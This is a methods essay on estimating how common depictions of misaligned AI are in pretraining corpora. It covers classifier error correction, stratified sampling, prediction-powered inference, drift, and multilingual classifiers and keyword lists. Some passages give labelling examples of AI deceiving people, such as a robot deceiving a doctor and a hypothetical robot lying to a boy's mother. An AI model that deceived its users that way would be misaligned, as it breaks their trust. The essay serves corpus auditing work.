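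## Estimating how common a rare category is

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, and one million of them (0.1%) depict misaligned AI. A researcher who doesn't know this proportion runs a classifier over the whole corpus. The classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which would be good for a label this difficult.

| | Depicts misaligned AI | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
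| Flagged | 900,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,890,000 |
| Not flagged | 100,000 | 989,010,000 | 989,110,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The classifier flags 10.89 million documents, or 1.09% of the corpus, but only 8.3% of them depict misaligned AI. Reporting the flagged share as the prevalence would give about eleven times the true figure.

False positives cause almost all of this error. Perfect recall would add 100,000 flags, less than 1% of the total. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about nine million, though slightly more than half of the remaining flags would still be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. It points out that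 poor recall can only lower a count by the share of documents missed, while false positives can inflate the count of a rare category without limit.

The same classifier would undercount a common category. Its false positives and missed documents cancel out when the prevalence is *f* ÷ (1 − *r* + *f*), where *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, which gives 9.1% here. The raw count is too high when the prevalence is below that level and too low when it is above.

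The blocklist of Tice and colleagues matched 9.30% of documents, but this figure is not a prevalence because some matches may be false. In Jaworski and Sutton's study of annual reports, all 40 flags for harm caused by AI in the validation set were false, so the label's precision there was zero.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests. It works equally well for classifiers. If π is the true prevalence, the flagged documents consist of true positives and false positives:

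flagged share = *r*π + *f*(1 − π) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)π

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.00089 ÷ 0.89, which is exactly 0.1%.

When a category is common, the correction may hardly change the estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined add-on packages for AI agents and flagged 26.1% as having security vulnerabilities. Correcting for a recall of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8% raised the figure to 26.5%.

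When the category is rare, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either has a large effect on the result. The table shows what happens if the researcher assumes 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, but the classifier performs differently on this corpus. The true prevalence is 0.1% in every row.

| Actual recall | Actual false positive rate | Flagged share | "Corrected" prevalence |
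|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.09% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.08% | 0.09% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 1.59% | 0.66% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 0.89% | −0.12% |

An error of half a percentage point in the false positive rate makes the prevalence estimate more than six times too high, while an error of ten percentage points in recall barely changes it.

The estimate in the last row is negative, which is impossible for a prevalence. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes, this happens whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, replaces negative estimates with zero. A reader could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the category is absent. The study's false positive rate of 3.2% came from three mistakes on 94 pairs,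 so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. Its confidence intervals account for this uncertainty by resampling the error rates along with the data.

### How many labels the correction needs

The variance of the corrected estimate, which determines the width of its confidence interval, is approximately

[V(flagged share) + π² V(*r*) + (1 − π)² V(*f*)] ÷ (*r* − *f*)²

where V is the sampling variance of each quantity. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) identifies the same three sources of uncertainty in surveys of Covid antibodies. In the running example, the flagged share comes from the whole corpus, so its variance is zero. Recall matters little because π² is one in a million. A hundred labelled documents from the category would keep its contribution below ±0.01 percentage points.

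The false positive rate gets almost full weight in the estimate. If people label 10,000 documents outside the category, the 95% confidence interval for the category's share is 0.1% ± 0.22 percentage points, which includes zero. Narrowing it to ±0.02 points would take about 1.2 million such labels.

A researcher could get the same precision by ignoring the classifier and having people label 96,000 random documents. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares using human labels to correct a judge model with using human labels alone. The corrected judge has the greatest advantage when the category makes up about half of the data. Even on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judge models tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

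They also give a rule for dividing labels between positives and negatives. Here it would suggest about 29 negatives for every positive, but it substitutes the flagged share for the prevalence, and the flagged share is eleven times too high. The variance formula itself gives about 330 negatives for every positive.

### Adjusted counting

In computer science, quantification means estimating the share of items in each class rather than labelling individual items. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) gives the example of a virus that is becoming resistant to an antibody treatment. A health agency may need to know what share of current strains is resistant, even if it can't be sure about any particular sample.

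The simplest method in this field, adjusted counting, uses the Rogan–Gladen formula.

1. Run the classifier on a reference set and measure its recall and false positive rate.
2. Run it on the corpus and record the flagged share.
3. Put the three numbers into the formula.

The reference set can have a different prevalence from the corpus. For example, half of its documents can depict misaligned AI. But the classifier must have the same recall and false positive rate on the reference set as on the corpus.

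The threshold also matters. Suppose a stricter one flags only a million documents, 600,000 of them correctly. Recall falls to 60%, but the false positive rate also falls, to 0.04%. If the true false positive rate is 50% higher than estimated, the corrected prevalence is 0.13%, compared with 0.66% for the same relative error with the looser threshold. A filter's threshold, chosen to catch as many documents as possible, is therefore a poor choice for an audit.

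Another method, the median sweep, applies the correction at many thresholds and takes the median result. Wu and Resnick (2024) say in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that this lacks a theoretical justification, although it has worked well on some datasets.

A mixture model uses the full range of scores. The researcher learns from the reference set how scores are distributed among documents in the category and among the rest. A program then mixes the two distributions at different prevalences and keeps the prevalence whose mixture best matches the scores in the corpus. For instance, 60% of the category and 0.04% of the rest score above the stricter threshold. If the prevalence is 0.1%, then 0.10% of the corpus should score above that threshold, and if it is 0.2%, then 0.16% should.

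Igiraneza and colleagues' method also compares score distributions, but it gives a range of plausible prevalences that reflects the limited size of both datasets. Their tests on real data used samples of 250 to 1,000 items. A category with 0.1% prevalence would typically appear once or not at all in such a sample, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method works for categories this rare.

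### Sampling by score band

A more reliable approach is to use the classifier only to decide which documents people should label. This is stratified sampling.

1. Divide the corpus into bands by classifier score and count the documents in each.
2. Choose random documents from every band and have people label them.
3. Multiply the share of positives in each band by the band's size, then add up the results.

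In the running example, the high band holds the million documents above the stricter threshold. The middle band holds the rest of the flagged documents, and the low band holds everything the classifier didn't flag.

| Score band | Documents | Human labels | Positives found | Estimated positives in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 600,000 |
| Middle | 9,890,000 | 8,000 | 243 | 300,000 |
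| Low | 989,110,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 60,000 | 1,448 | 999,000 |

If *W* is a band's share of the corpus, *p* its share of positives and *n* its number of labels, then

prevalence = Σ *Wp*

variance = Σ *W*² *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Here the estimate is 0.1% and the interval is 0.09% to 0.11%. Labelling 60,000 randomly chosen documents would give an interval of 0.075% to 0.125%, and random sampling would need about 410,000 labels to match the width of the stratified interval.

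Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low band. Each positive found there represents nearly 20,000 documents, so finding eight instead of five would raise the total by about 59,000. The formula is also only approximate when the count is this small. Allowing for the count's lopsided uncertainty changes the interval to about 0.092% to 0.114%.

People have to label about 38,000 documents from the low band to keep its own contribution within ±0.01 points, and 152,000 to halve that margin. A sample of 1,000 is too small, even though nearly all of the documents will be irrelevant, because finding no positives in it is consistent with a true share of up to 0.3%. In this band, that would mean three million missed documents, three times as many as the whole category contains.

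Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing a fixed number of labels, gives each band a share proportional to *W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). It would put 82% of the labels in the low band, close to the division in the table. The researcher has to guess each *p* first, usually from a small pilot sample.

At one minute per document, 60,000 labels would take 1,000 hours. Using a judge model for the low band would save most of that time, but if it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the 50,000 documents there, the band would have about 55 positives instead of five, and the estimate for the whole corpus would double. People could remove these false positives by checking the 55, but they would not find any positives the judge had missed.

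*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling for reports that EU law requires from online platforms. An inaccurate or unfair classifier can widen the interval but can't bias the result, because people make the final decision on every sampled item. This holds only if the researcher samples randomly within each band and the human labels are correct.

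Pinterest uses a smoother version of this design. Items with higher scores and more views are more likely to enter the sample, and each label gets a weight equal to one divided by its probability of selection. At the same cost, using the scores gave samples with 6 to 11 times as many positives as sampling by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a badly degraded scoring model made the interval 63% wider but moved the average estimate by no more than 0.3% of its value. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which favours high scores more strongly, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities dominated the estimate.

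### Correcting predictions with human labels

Stratified sampling uses the classifier to choose documents but leaves its predictions out of the final calculation. Prediction-powered inference puts them in. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average prediction for the whole corpus, then subtract the average error measured on a labelled sample:

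prevalence = average prediction − average of (prediction − human label)

Suppose people label 100,000 random documents from the running example. The classifier flags 1,089 of them, but only 100 belong to the category. Its average prediction is therefore too high by 989 ÷ 100,000, or 0.989 percentage points. Subtracting this from the flagged share of 1.089% gives 0.1%.

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

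1.96 × √(V(prediction − label) ÷ *n* + V(prediction) ÷ *N*)

where *n* is the number of labelled documents, *N* is the number in the corpus, and V is now the variance across individual documents. The method makes no assumptions about the classifier, but the labelled documents have to come from the same distribution as the corpus.

Here the interval is ±0.062 points, while the 100,000 human labels alone would give ±0.020. The classifier makes ten times as many mistakes as there are positives, so adding its predictions mostly adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a parameter, λ, that sets the weight of the predictions. The method uses only human labels when λ is 0 and is the same as the original version when λ is 1. The best value here is about 0.08, which shrinks the interval to ±0.019, barely narrower than with human labels alone.

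The interval narrows to ±0.016 points if the researcher replaces each yes-or-no flag with a better prediction, the share of positives in the document's score band. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combine the method with sampling by band in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They expect the biggest gains where the automatic labeller's accuracy differs between bands, as it does in this example.

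In design-based supervised learning, researchers can give documents different chances of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, calculate a corrected label for every document in the corpus:

corrected label = *g* + (*R* ÷ *q*) × (*Y* − *g*)

*g* is the prediction, *Y* is the human label, and *q* is the probability that the researcher will choose the document for human labelling. *R* is 1 if the researcher chose the document and 0 otherwise, so a document that wasn't chosen keeps its prediction. The estimated prevalence is the average of the corrected labels.

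In the high band, *g* is 0.6 and *q* is 1 in 500. A chosen document gets a corrected label of 0.6 + 500 × 0.4, or 200.6, if it belongs to the category, and −299.4 if it doesn't. These values make no sense for single documents, but they average out correctly. With 1,200 positives among the 2,000 chosen documents, the corrections cancel and the band's total stays at 600,000. With 1,000 positives, the corrections lower the total to 500,000.

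The researcher must know each document's probability of selection, *q*, which must be greater than zero. Labelling only flagged documents breaks this rule because unflagged documents then have no chance of selection.

The corrected labels can also be used in a regression, for example to test whether depictions of misaligned AI are more common in some years or genres. Uncorrected labels are risky here. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected automatic labels contained the true value only 40% of the time, even though the labels were 90% accurate.

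### How a false trend appears

A false positive rate is an average over different kinds of page. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless pages about AI but only 0.5% of pages on other subjects. If harmless AI pages make up 5.3% of the corpus, its overall false positive rate is 1%. If they make up 10.5% a few years later, the rate is 1.5%, even though the same classifier is just as accurate on each kind of page.

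A researcher who measured the 1% error rate in the first year and reused it would report that depictions of misaligned AI had risen from 0.1% to 0.66% of the corpus. The true share would still be 0.1%, and the apparent rise would come from people writing more harmless pages about AI, perhaps chatbot reviews. Similarly, applying error rates from a general web crawl to a technology news site can make these depictions look much more common there than they are.

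The methods depend on different things staying the same.

| Method | What must be the same in the labelled documents and the corpus |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, adjusted counting | Recall and false positive rate |
| Mixture model | The spread of scores within the category and outside it |
| Score bands with labels from another corpus | The share of positives in each band |
| Prediction-powered inference | The mix of documents |
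| Stratified sampling, design-based supervised learning | Nothing, because the labelled documents come from the corpus itself, with known probabilities |

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes the two main kinds of change. In label shift, the share of positives changes, but the documents within each class stay similar. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate remains unbiased under label shift, while prediction-powered inference is biased if its labels come from the old data. In covariate shift, the mix of documents changes, so recall and the false positive rate may change too.

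Reusing old estimates of the share of positives in each band can hide a real trend. If the prevalence in the example doubled to 0.2% and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would flag 11.78 million documents, and 15% of them would be true positives instead of 8.3%. A researcher who kept using the old shares would report that prevalence had risen by less than 10%.

Wu and Resnick simulated both kinds of change, with one strong and one weak classifier. In two of their simulations, the label determines the text, as when a reviewer dislikes a product and then writes the review. In the other two, the text determines the label, as when readers decide whether a comment is toxic.

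| Simulation | True share | Mixture model | Reused calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines text, strong classifier | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Label determines text, weak classifier | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Text determines label, strong classifier | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Text determines label, weak classifier | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

"Reused calibration" means applying the old relationship between a score and the chance of being positive. The wrong assumption caused limited error with the strong classifier but gave useless results with the weak one. For depictions of AI, the category could plausibly determine the words, or the words the category. An author may decide to write about a treacherous robot and then choose the words, but a labeller decides from the words whether the robot is misaligned.

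The choice of method also mattered on real data. Wu and Resnick used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, to estimate the share of toxic comments on news stories in each week of 2022. They had people label about 1,150 comments from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, all posted in August 2021. In May 2022, the classifier began giving many comments much lower scores. Estimates from the raw scores and the mixture model both fell sharply. Wu and Resnick had also scored the labelled comments with the new version and recalibrated it, and the recalibrated estimates changed only slightly. Late in the year, the mixture model and recalibration gave different answers about whether Twitter or Reddit was more toxic.

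Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, tested reused score bands at Pinterest, which labels new samples daily and applies the results to about 100 product experiments a day. The method's 95% interval contained the direct estimate from a judge model in 92% of about 300 checks. But when one experiment filtered content by score, estimates from the bands showed reductions of 27% and 36% in two categories, while the judge's estimates showed 19% and 24%. Cleaning a corpus with a classifier and then using the same classifier to measure what is left could produce a more extreme version of this error. In the running example, removing every flagged document would leave 100,000 depictions of misaligned AI, and the classifier would find none of them.

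Comparisons are safer when error rates are constant. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the false positives then cancel when one flagged share is subtracted from another. The result is the true difference multiplied by *r* − *f*, here 0.89, so it is too small but has the right sign. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming constant error rates by default. It recommends measuring *r* − *f* separately for each group and reporting the gap with a confidence interval, because even a modest remaining bias can reverse a close comparison. An audit covering several years would therefore need newly labelled documents from every year.

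### The baseline in Pew's study

Pew Research Center's 2021 figures for AI-written pages predate ChatGPT, so they serve as a baseline for false positives. The table compares the shares of pages flagged for the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2026.

| Domain | 2021 | 2026 | Pages in 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
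| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 669 |

The 2021 figures suggest that the false positive rate differs by kind of site. The low figure for .gov is based on only about two flagged pages, but the gap between .com and .edu is hard to explain by chance. Correcting the 2026 .edu figure with the .com baseline would give a negative share. With its own baseline, .edu shows a small rise, but the samples are too small to rule out chance, and the .gov rise is even less certain.

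For .com pages, the correction changes little because the category is no longer rare. The corrected share is 8.4% if the detector catches every AI-written page and 10.5% if it catches 80% of them. The .com baseline stayed between 1.04% and 1.09% throughout 2021 and 2022, so a drifting error rate is unlikely to explain a rise to more than 9%, though it could account for a little of the rise if people have started to write more like chatbots.

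Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, Pangram. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, with a kappa of 0.61. The commercial detector gave very low figures for the early crawls, which is further evidence that the 1% was mostly false positives.

### A language variety in 12 corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining corpora for something rarer still, African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use. They estimated with a classifier that its share of documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, an educational corpus they used as a baseline.

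Rates this low could come entirely from false positives. Wrongly flagging one document in 14,000 would be enough to produce RedPajama's 0.007%. Differences between corpora could also reflect how many misleading documents each contains.

Deas and colleagues had three native speakers who had studied linguistics check flagged texts from C4, a corpus made from Common Crawl.

| Classifier's probability | Documents in C4 | Share that people confirmed |
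|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Precision was lowest where the classifier was most confident, so raising the threshold would have reduced precision. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. A calibration method that requires the probability that a document is positive to rise with its score would misrepresent this classifier, but stratified sampling doesn't require this.

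Multiplying each band's size by its confirmed share gives about 25,000 genuine documents out of 60,000. This estimate covers only those 60,000, whereas the classifier labelled 280,604 documents in C4 as African American Language, most of them presumably with probabilities below 0.5. The speakers also checked only texts that the classifier had flagged, so their check doesn't measure how many it missed. The true share in C4 could be lower or higher than the reported 0.07%, and finding out would require people to read a large random sample of the documents the classifier didn't flag.

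## Carrying a classifier into other languages

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) note in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* that less than half of the web's content is in English. Yet the blocklist of Tice and colleagues contains English terms, and Pew Research Center sampled only English pages. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web corpus covering 1,868 combinations of language and script, far too many to label a training set for each. Researchers therefore try to train a classifier on English labels and run it on pages in another language, such as Finnish. This is called zero-shot transfer because the classifier is trained on no labelled examples in the new language.

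### How English labels can work on a Finnish page

Zero-shot transfer relies on a multilingual encoder, which is trained on text in many languages. The encoder tends to turn texts with the same meaning into similar lists of numbers, even when they are in different languages.

Suppose a toy encoder turns each text into two numbers. "The robot lied to the nurse" becomes (0.8, 0.1), and the Finnish version, "Robotti valehteli hoitajalle", becomes (0.7, 0.2). A classifier trained on English examples to flag texts whose first number is above 0.5 will flag both. If the encoder had been trained on very little Finnish, it might turn the Finnish sentence into (0.3, 0.4), and the classifier would miss it.

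XLM-R, released in 2019, was the standard multilingual encoder for years. It covers 100 languages and processes 512 tokens at a time. The newer mmBERT covers 1,833 languages and processes up to 8,192 tokens. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained it on 60 languages, then 110, and added the rest only in the last stage. By then, it could learn Faroese quickly because it had already learned Icelandic.

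XNLI measures how well a model can judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models learn the task from English examples and are then tested in other languages. The base version of mmBERT averaged 77.1%, against 74.6% for XLM-R. mmBERT's accuracy was 85.9% in English, but fell to 81.2% in Spanish, 74.5% in Arabic and 71.1% in Hindi, drops of about 5 to 15 percentage points.

### Translating pages or labelling them directly

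A researcher can machine-translate every Finnish page into English and use the English classifier, or machine-translate the English training set into Finnish and train a new classifier on it. Another option is to have a judge model label Finnish pages directly and train a student model on those labels.

The table gives rough costs, assuming 1,000 tokens per page, a training set of 500,000 pages, $3 per GPU-hour, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at batch prices as both translator and judge.

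| Method | Preparing one language | Running on a billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| English labels and a multilingual encoder | $0 | $6,600 |
| Translate the training set | $150 | $6,600 |
| Judge labels pages in the language, student learns from them | $25 | $6,600 |
| Translate every page into English | $0 | $300,000 |
| Judge reads every page | $0 | $50,000 |

Translating the whole corpus makes little sense at these prices, because the same model could label the original pages for a sixth of the cost. Translating the training set also costs more than labelling pages written in the target language, and the translated pages keep their original subjects, so a Finnish training set can include pages about dentists in Ohio. Translation is more useful for documents that are expensive to replace, such as those labelled by hand.

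There is limited evidence on which method is most accurate. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that zero-shot transfer with the large version of XLM-R beat both translation methods. But the task was to label particular words, so each label also had to end up on the right word of the translation, which isn't a problem when labelling whole pages.

The direction of transfer matters too. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) tested models that sort sentences by their role in a paper. For one model, macro-F1 averaged 0.611 when the training and test languages were the same and 0.525 when they differed. It scored 0.642 when trained on Japanese and tested on Chinese, but 0.451 in the reverse direction.

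### Quality filters for dozens of languages

The largest tests of these methods come from filters for text quality. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) describes JQL, a filter built to find educational pages in 35 languages. Three judge models scored more than 14 million pages on a scale from 0 to 5. Their instructions were in English for every language, which at least kept the wording of the definition constant.

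Each student combined an existing multilingual encoder, left unchanged, with a small network that turned the encoder's output into a score. The students' rankings correlated with human ones at about 0.72 to 0.74 on average. They did noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the encoder had been trained on little text in those languages. The judges used about 24,500 GPU-hours, but the students stopped improving after roughly 500,000 training pages, so a much smaller labelling run would have been enough.

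Reading up to 8,192 tokens of each page instead of 512 also improved performance by about 7 percentage points on average, and by up to 12 for languages such as Irish and Maltese.

JQL did about as well in Arabic, Thai and Chinese, although the students had no training labels in those languages. However, the human-labelled test set consisted of 511 English web pages and their machine translations. The results therefore show that JQL can judge an English page translated into Thai, which is easier than judging a page that a Thai author wrote for Thai readers. A test set of AI stories built the same way might cover 35 languages but contain only stories first written in English.

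Better evidence comes from training language models on native pages. In all three languages, models trained on JQL's selection did better than those trained on the text that FineWeb2's hand-written rules kept. JQL kept 2% more Arabic text than those rules but 40% less Thai, so at least one of the filters was much stricter in one language than in the other.

Messmer and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 20 languages to make FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered version of FineWeb2. They ran XLM-R on the first 512 tokens of every page, which took about 4,000 GPU-hours. Each classifier then took minutes to train. It learned to distinguish exam questions, chatbot conversations and similar material from random web pages.

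Tests of the method kept the top 10% of pages in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish to leave enough text for training. Models trained on the filtered Chinese, German and French text matched the unfiltered baseline after about a sixth as much training. The gains in Arabic and Danish were smaller.

Training a separate classifier for each language keeps one language's biases out of another, but the same label can then mean different things in different languages. In one collection of exam questions, most of the German ones came from driving tests. A German classifier trained only on these would associate knowledge mainly with driving. The label "about AI" could vary in the same way if the French examples came from film reviews and the German ones from factory safety manuals.

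### English classifiers on foreign pages

Ostendorff ran JQL and the FineWeb2-HQ classifier on non-English pages from Common Crawl, alongside several fastText classifiers trained on English. The DCLM quality classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005. Nvidia's Nemotron quality classifier scored English sites higher, with a median of 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English sites.

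With DCLM, a threshold of 0.1 would keep more than half of the non-English sites and fewer than a tenth of the English ones. If an English classifier for hostile AI made the same kind of error, it would make the topic look far more common in other languages than it is.

A classifier may work poorly in other languages even if its scores look similar across them. The fastText version of FineWeb's educational classifier had almost the same median score for English and non-English sites, 0.20 and 0.21. On English sites, its scores had a correlation of 0.24 with how central a site was in the web's network of links. On non-English sites, the correlation was only 0.02, compared with 0.14 for JQL and 0.19 for FineWeb2-HQ. The drop would make sense if the English classifier's scores on non-English pages were mostly noise, although centrality isn't a measure of quality.

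### Genre across languages

Researchers have tested genre classifiers more directly, on pages that people labelled in the original language. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) reports that classifiers trained only on English could outperform an older method trained directly on French, Swedish or Finnish.

Henriksson and colleagues trained their classifier on five languages together, then left out each language in turn and measured the F1 score.

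| Test language | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72% | 64% |
| Finnish | 79% | 72% |
| French | 75% | 72% |
| Swedish | 81% | 78% |
| Turkish | 78% | 68% |

On 11 further languages with no training labels, the classifier's F1 averaged 66%, ranging from 51% in Japanese to 82% in Urdu. Similarity to English doesn't explain the range, since Spanish scored only 61%. Some of the variation may come from the test sets, which were small (100 pages in Spanish and 68 in Farsi) and had different annotators. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* applies this classifier to its web corpus only in languages that XLM-R covers.

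The X-GENRE classifier's results look much better. Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) trained it on about 1,800 English and Slovenian texts. Without further training, it reached macro-F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.95 in Croatian, Macedonian, Turkish and Ukrainian, and 0.80 to 0.85 in Albanian, Catalan, Greek and Icelandic.

These scores leave out predictions of "other" and predictions with a confidence of 0.8 or less. With the same exclusions, the English score was 0.92, but *AGILE*, a benchmark for genre classifiers, lists 0.69 for the same classifier on English. Excluding difficult pages probably accounts for much of the difference. Excluding them is reasonable when collecting clear examples, but an audit has to count them too.

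### One term list in French and German

None of these classifiers identifies text about AI, and no one appears to have published one that does and tested it in several languages. The problems specific to AI are easiest to see with keywords. These six terms would fit the blocklist of Tice and colleagues, which ignores capitalization and pairs entities with negative terms.

| English | French | German |
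|---|---|---|
| AI | IA | KI |
| robot | robot | Roboter |
| kills | tue | tötet, bringt … um |
| deceives | trompe | täuscht |
| goals | buts, objectifs | Ziele |
| HAL 9000 | CARL 500 | HAL 9000 |

The French keyword list has to exclude the English abbreviation "AI". "J'ai" means "I have", and a typical whole-word search treats the apostrophe as a break, so "ai" would match a large share of French blogs. "Ai" also means "to the" in Italian and "who" in Vietnamese. "IA" works in French and Spanish as long as the filter matches whole words. Otherwise, it would also match Spanish words such as "historia" and "familia".

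Translating a search term can remove false matches or add new ones. In English, "goals" matches a school newsletter about a robot that scored two goals. The German "Ziele" would not match the same story in German, because it means aims, and goals in football are "Tore". The French "buts" has both meanings. "Objectifs" avoids the football meaning but can also mean camera lenses.

"Deceives" causes a more serious problem in both languages:

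> L'IA trompe le médecin. / Die KI täuscht den Arzt. (The AI deceives the doctor.)

> L'IA se trompe. / Die KI täuscht sich. (The AI is mistaken.)

The filter flags all four sentences, although the second pair describes an honest mistake, which the depiction codebook doesn't count as misalignment.

German also hides some of the words the filter needs:

> Der Haushaltsroboter bringt den Gärtner um. (The household robot kills the gardener.)

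A whole-word filter that looks for "Roboter" (robot) and "umbringt" (kills) finds neither, because "Roboter" is part of a longer word and the verb is split in two, with its object in between. Searching inside words would find "Roboter", but would also find "KI" (AI) in "Kind" (child) and "Kirche" (church).

Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so whole-word matching can fail. Many programs treat Chinese characters as letters, so they can't find "AI" as a separate word in "用AI写诗" (writing poems with AI). A better rule is to accept "AI" when no Latin letter comes directly before or after it. The keyword list also needs two terms for artificial intelligence, 人工智能 for mainland China and 人工智慧 for Taiwan.

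Brand names such as ChatGPT and OpenAI keep their spelling in most languages, so searching for them can find relevant pages almost anywhere. But the results favour news and reviews of American products over fiction and pages about local chatbots.

An English list of fictional machines works less well in other languages. HAL 9000 became CARL 500 in the French version of *2001*, and the list probably lacks Alpha 60, the computer that rules a city in the French film *Alphaville*. Native speakers can add such names, or find them by running the keyword discovery method of King and colleagues on stories in their own language.

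A multilingual encoder avoids most of the spelling problems, since it represents meaning instead of matching strings. But it could still miss a page that mentions Alpha 60 without calling it a computer, especially if every machine in the English training examples was American.

### A missed robot and a disputed label

*Doraemon* is a long-running Japanese comic about a robot cat from the future who lives with a schoolboy and lends him gadgets. A classifier trained on English labels could go wrong in two quite different ways on pages about the cat.

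The classifier may miss a page about an AI if the text doesn't say that the character is one. Japanese readers know that Doraemon is a robot, so a fan's account of an episode may never mention it. If people who know the comic agree that the page belongs in the category, the classifier's label is wrong, and adding Japanese examples to its training set could help.

The labellers may also disagree about what the label means. In an episode where Doraemon tells the boy's mother that her son is studying when he is out playing baseball, one labeller might see an AI deceiving a user and choose "misaligned". Another, who grew up with robots as ordinary characters in family stories, might see a friend covering for a friend and not think of the mother as a user.

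More training examples won't settle this disagreement, because the labellers disagree about which answer the classifier should learn. The codebook needs a rule, such as counting a household robot's family as its users. This example is hypothetical, and two labellers from the same country could also disagree this way. But if labellers working in different languages tend to choose different answers, auditors will mistake a difference in labelling for a difference in what people write.

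### How one threshold creates a false difference

A classifier can also create an apparent difference between languages even when everyone agrees on the labels. For example, if misaligned AIs were equally common in English and German documents, a classifier with 90% recall in English and 50% in German at the same threshold could make them seem more common in English.

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
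| All pages | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pages showing a misaligned AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Other pages wrongly flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Share of all pages flagged | 1.00% | 0.60% |

Anyone comparing the flagged shares would conclude that such depictions are two-thirds more common in English. Unequal false positive rates would also distort the comparison.

*DAiSy* (2026) describes a quality filter that uses the same threshold for French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. From a pool of 2.37 billion documents in these languages, it kept the 1.56% that scored at least 3 out of 5. Ali and colleagues warn against fixed thresholds because student models trained on different judges' labels assign different scores, even when they rank pages in a similar order. They recommend keeping a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring pages instead.

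In an audit, though, flagging the top 1% of pages in each language would make every language appear to have the same share of pages about misaligned AIs, even if the true shares differ.

### What a reference set needs in each language

To check whether a classifier's recall differs between languages, researchers need a reference set for each language, with pages written by people in that language and labelled by fluent speakers. If the classifier found 180 of 200 relevant English pages but only 100 of 200 German ones, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The researchers could then set a separate threshold for German or correct each language's estimate with its own error rates.

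If 1% of pages are relevant, finding 200 of them would require checking about 20,000 random pages per language, or 400,000 for 20 languages, though sampling by score band reduces the work. Henriksson and colleagues used test sets of about 100 pages for some languages. Sets of that size suit common genres, but would typically contain only one page from a category this rare.

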